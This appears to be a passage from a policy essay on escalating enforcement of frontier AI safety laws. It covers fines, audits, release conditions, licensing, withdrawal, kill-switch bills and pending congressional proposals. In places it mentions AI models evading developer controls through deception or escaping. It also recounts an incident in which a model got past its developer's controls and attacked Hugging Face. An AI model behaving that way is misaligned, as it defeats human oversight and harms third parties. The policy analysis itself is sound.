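|---|---|
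| $1 million (one violation in California) | No chance is high enough |
| $7 million (three successive violations in New York) | No chance is high enough |
| $90 million (a tenth of the EU maximum) | About 56% |
| $900 million (the EU maximum of 3% of turnover) | About 5.6% |

California's fine hardly changes the sum. Even if the company were certain to pay $1 million, it would still be $49 million better off.

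The European maximum deters on its own if the company faces more than a 5.6% chance ($50 million divided by $900 million) that the regulator will discover the breach, prove it and impose the full amount. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine a tenth as large would deter only if the company had a better than even chance of paying it. If the full fine arrives two years later and the company discounts the future by 20% a year, $900 million has the effect of $576 million, and the necessary chance rises to 8.7%.

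No fine in the table would stop a company that expected to gain $1 billion in business by releasing first. Legislators could raise the maximum or fine the company for each day a breach continues. A fine of $1 million a day would reach $90 million after three months. An order to withhold the model would be more direct.

### A ladder with seven steps

Existing laws and recent proposals contain the parts of a workable system for escalating enforcement, but no government has adopted them all. The triggers below are one way to combine them.

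| Step | What should trigger it? | Who decides? | What evidence is needed? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer's size, or a new frontier model | The legislature, through a fixed threshold | Revenue and computing records | Companies write rules that suit themselves |
| Named breach | A missing document or broken promise that the company doesn't correct after notice | The regulator | The promise, the company's conduct and its reply | A mistaken accusation does lasting damage |
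| Compulsory audit | The calendar, plus any serious incident or disputed claim | The legislature for routine audits, the regulator for extra ones | Grounds to doubt what the company published | Few auditors are qualified and independent |
| Fine | Concealment, a false statement or a repeated breach | The regulator or a court | Proof of the breach and of who was responsible | Companies promise less, or treat fines as a business cost |
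| Release conditions | A dangerous test result, or safeguards that fail | The regulator, with a quick appeal | Test results and a trial of the safeguards | Scientists disagree about the tests |
| Approval before release | A model in a class that could cause severe harm | The regulator | The developer's safety case and independent tests | Delay, and high costs for new companies |
| Withdrawal | Serious danger from a model already in use | A senior official, with a court review soon after | Evidence of the danger and of what a shutdown would disrupt | Customers lose a tool they rely on, and copies may survive |

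The hypothetical developer with the late system card would start at two different steps. For the three-week delay and the missing cyberattack test, the regulator would send a notice with a short deadline and name the company publicly if it didn't respond. But the developer also released its model before the safeguards were ready, even though the model had crossed a danger threshold. For that, the regulator should go directly to release conditions, such as requiring the developer to switch off the model's cyber abilities until the safeguards work.

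The later steps need better evidence because mistakes there do more harm, but regulators can't always wait for certainty. A regulator could suspend a release for two weeks on a credible test result and require stronger proof to extend the suspension. The company would lose little if the result turned out to be wrong.

### From publication to audit

A publication duty needs a clear definition of who must publish and which events they must report. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would have covered frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million. Its definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, did not require actual harm, so a developer might have had to report an escaped agent before it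 hurt anyone. But the draft left out models that use deception to evade their developer's controls, which California's law includes.

Officials seldom say publicly that a company has broken a promise, although doing so takes almost no resources. Campaigners such as the Midas Project do it instead, but a company can dismiss them as hostile. An official finding would carry more weight with customers and investors, and it would settle what the company's promise meant. The regulator should publish the company's reply alongside the finding, because the company may have a good explanation.

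Legislators have found compulsory audits much harder to pass than publication duties. CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept a similar requirement in the law it passed in 2026.

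In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that included annual audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal provision by provision. The audits would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator, who could compare the two.

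Supporters of private auditing hope that competition will improve it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, called in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for a market of independent verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability would have to be strong, because if developers choose their verifiers and nobody rechecks the work, verifiers will compete to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did. Khan points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

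### Conditions, approval and withdrawal

Under release conditions, a developer may release its model unless the regulator objects, whereas licensing requires the regulator's approval first. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure, because only licensing then holds up the release.

OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The company's 2026 proposal would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to complete evaluations on time.

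Suppose the agency has four teams, each evaluation takes 60 days, and developers submit 36 models a year. The teams can finish about 24. Under a deadline like OpenAI's, the other 12 would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Licensing would hold them in a queue, even though some are harmless. A sensible compromise would let minor updates through automatically and make new models wait if early tests found a severe risk.

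The wording of the trigger determines how often a regulator could use the power of withdrawal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

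In the cyberattack on Hugging Face, a model got past its developer's controls, but the known damage was not close to $1 billion, so the government probably could not have used this power to stop the model. It is also hard to prove that harm is "imminent". If a model gave novices a 1% chance of causing 50,000 casualties, the expected toll would be 500 casualties, but a company could argue that nothing was about to happen.

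The journalist Shakeel Hashim objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic describes its policies as sensible and says Congress should adopt them. A narrow trigger would make it harder for an administration to block a company's model for political reasons. But a judge could guard against such abuse by reviewing any order to block a model within days, and the law would not have to wait until 50 casualties were imminent.

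The federal government has shown that it can restrict a model without a frontier AI law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls limit who may use a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that would be just as dangerous if Americans used it.

A withdrawal order also works only if the company can carry it out. State legislators lost interest in compulsory shutdown capabilities after California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress revived the idea with a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This works for a model that runs on the developer's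 computers. If the developer has published the weights, others can keep running their copies, so a regulator has to act before release.

### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares how far three bills would go. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

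| Proposal | Furthest step on the ladder | Who tests the models? | What happens to state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Blocking dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A license for each advanced model before release | Independent verification organizations | Stronger ones survive |
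| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Binding standards, blocked releases and emergency orders to halt a model | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocking a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Federal law overrides some |
| OpenAI's proposal | Compulsory evaluation with no power to block | A federal center | Federal law overrides those on the same risks |

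The FRONTIER Act has changed since its bipartisan introduction in July. The original bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

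The MONITOR Act comes closest to the traditional licensing of medicines or aircraft. The type of model would trigger the need for approval, even if the developer had a perfect record. Approval before release may come too late for a model used only for internal research, like the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The draft SAFE AI Act covers most of the steps in escalating enforcement. Government evaluators would test models before a developer deployed them, whether internally or externally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft also provides for civil penalties.

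In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the power to stop a model is for cases of "serious and immediate danger". This test is broader than Anthropic's because it sets no minimum number of casualties, but a court would have to decide what counts as serious.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which improves the prospects for all three bills. But the President can veto them, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

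### Turning the White House accord into law

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 already describes controls, internal reviews, an external auditor and a board committee, so Congress could use it as the starting point for a statute. Two weeks before the signing, Senator Adam Schiff argued for a similar step in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that only legislation could make every company accept them.

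Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This begins to fill one gap in the accord, because the public can now tell when a company is late. But the accord still has no sanction for missing the deadline, and a company could meet it by hiring a weak auditor.

A statute would need to define who may serve as an auditor, give the regulator a copy of each report, and set a period for the board to fix a problem or explain in writing why it won't. If the board did neither, the regulator could publicly name the company and order it to fix the problem. With these additions, the accord's four layers would become the bottom half of an enforcement ladder, and companies would still be free to organize the work within them.

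### Liability and a safe harbor

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue a developer for compensation, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on a regulator noticing the breach. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, if an AI agent attacks a company's servers, the company has to show that the developer was careless. If courts read the new rule as strict liability, the company would only have to show that the developer's model carried out the attack and caused the loss. In October, a House Democrat also proposed a draft to make suing AI developers easier, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

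Companies often ask for a safe harbor from lawsuits in return. OpenAI's proposal accepts liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbor. Khan considers this the part of the proposal that would give its other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle and leaves others to write a workable standard.

A blanket safe harbor would be a mistake. If passing an audit protected a developer from a $5 billion lawsuit, the developer would have a strong incentive to find an auditor who never failed anyone. A narrower safe harbor could protect companies that promptly report their own mistakes.

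Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous incident that hurt nobody. Reporting it would lead to a $10 million fine. Keeping quiet carries a 20% chance of being caught and fined $40 million, an expected cost of $8 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If the law waives the fine for prompt reports, reporting becomes cheaper.

For decades, pilots in the United States have usually been able to avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI developers should also exclude deliberate breaches, and it should leave victims free to sue and let the regulator restrict the model involved.

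Liability can't replace the upper steps, because claimants usually can't sue until harm has occurred. It would work best for incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, where the losses are moderate and the victim can identify the model.

### Can a regulator keep up?

Every step above publication needs staff who understand frontier models, and developers can pay those people far more than a government can. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 200 people, or ten teams the size of those that inspect American nuclear plants. This would be enough to begin serious work with the few leading developers. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and it often appropriates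 less than it authorizes.

Agreeing on definitions also takes time. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still hadn't settled which incidents were serious enough to report. Defining "severe risk" and "loss of control" could take longer, because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure them.

The order of reforms therefore matters. If Congress overrides state laws before a federal regulator has working standards, developers could spend years bound by neither. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far but judged it harmful on balance as written, because it would override so many state laws. The three December bills avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

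Capture is the danger that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Licensing increases this danger because one agency's decision can be worth billions of dollars to a developer. Khan observes that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here is the industry. Requiring the agency to publish draft rules, take comments and give reasons would help, though it would slow the agency down somewhat.

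Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to take legal action when the regulator fails to. A weaker version would suit AI better, since some test results could help an attacker. Groups with security clearance could see the evidence, and other groups could demand a written decision on their complaints by a set deadline. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI would then at least get an official answer.

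### Smaller companies and competition with China

Compliance costs fall most heavily on new companies. A $5 million evaluation is 10% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 million a year, but 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. Khan also doubts that OpenAI's promise to protect small firms means much until somebody decides where the threshold is and who pays.

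A revenue threshold is reasonable for paperwork, because paperwork is expensive for a small company and the public learns little from it if the company's models are weak. The threshold is harder to defend for release conditions, because a small developer's model could be just as dangerous as Google's. The government could deal with this by paying for the evaluations itself and choosing which models to test based on their capabilities.

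Opponents of strict rules also warn that the United States could fall behind China. CSIS explains that the Trump administration has made winning that race the center of its AI policy. The length of the delay depends on how the reviews work. If each approval takes 30 days, every model comes out 30 days later, but the delays don't accumulate unless a developer has to wait for one approval before starting on the next model. A developer with a six-month lead would lose a sixth of it. The federal government's voluntary review already allows for up to 30 days of testing, so developers could adapt to a similar period.

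A limit on the growth of capabilities would put American developers at a greater disadvantage, because it could slow them year after year while Chinese developers continued. This is the best reason to pair such limits with an international agreement. The European Union renewed its push for a global AI pact after the midterms, and campaigners there have asked it to back a Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada, according to Uuk. Neither effort had produced binding limits by early December. Meanwhile, the United States could apply its release conditions to Chinese models sold to American customers, so that American and Chinese developers at least faced the same rules in the American market.

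### Should approval come first?

Some critics reject gradual escalation for the most serious risks. In September, a coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI already presented catastrophic risks. They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards and to require independent audits. They acknowledged that developers had made progress on voluntary transparency but said it would fall short without such standards.

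The repeated game supports part of their case. A regulator should not have to let a developer release even one dangerous model to learn that the developer is untrustworthy. Aircraft makers need approval before their planes carry passengers, however well the makers have behaved. Khan reports that in June Anthropic itself proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests.

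The strongest objection to full licensing is that AI evaluators have no standard for a model that might escape human control comparable to what aviation regulators know about safe wings. Without a good test, an agency might approve dangerous models and give customers false confidence, or reject safe ones arbitrarily. CSIS also found that the most burdensome state bills failed while lighter ones became law, so insisting on full licensing could leave a country with no new rules.

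Approval doesn't have to wait for a complete science of AI safety. An agency could begin with what engineers can already check, such as whether a test environment keeps a model off the internet, whether monitoring alarms reach someone with the authority to act, and whether the developer can shut the model down. A developer that failed any check would have to fix the problem before giving the model wider access. Passing these checks wouldn't prove that a model was safe, but the events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that even a leading developer can fail them.

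The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could order a company to stop but would have few agreed tests for when to do so. The new agency could therefore sensibly start with basic checks on containment and shutdown.
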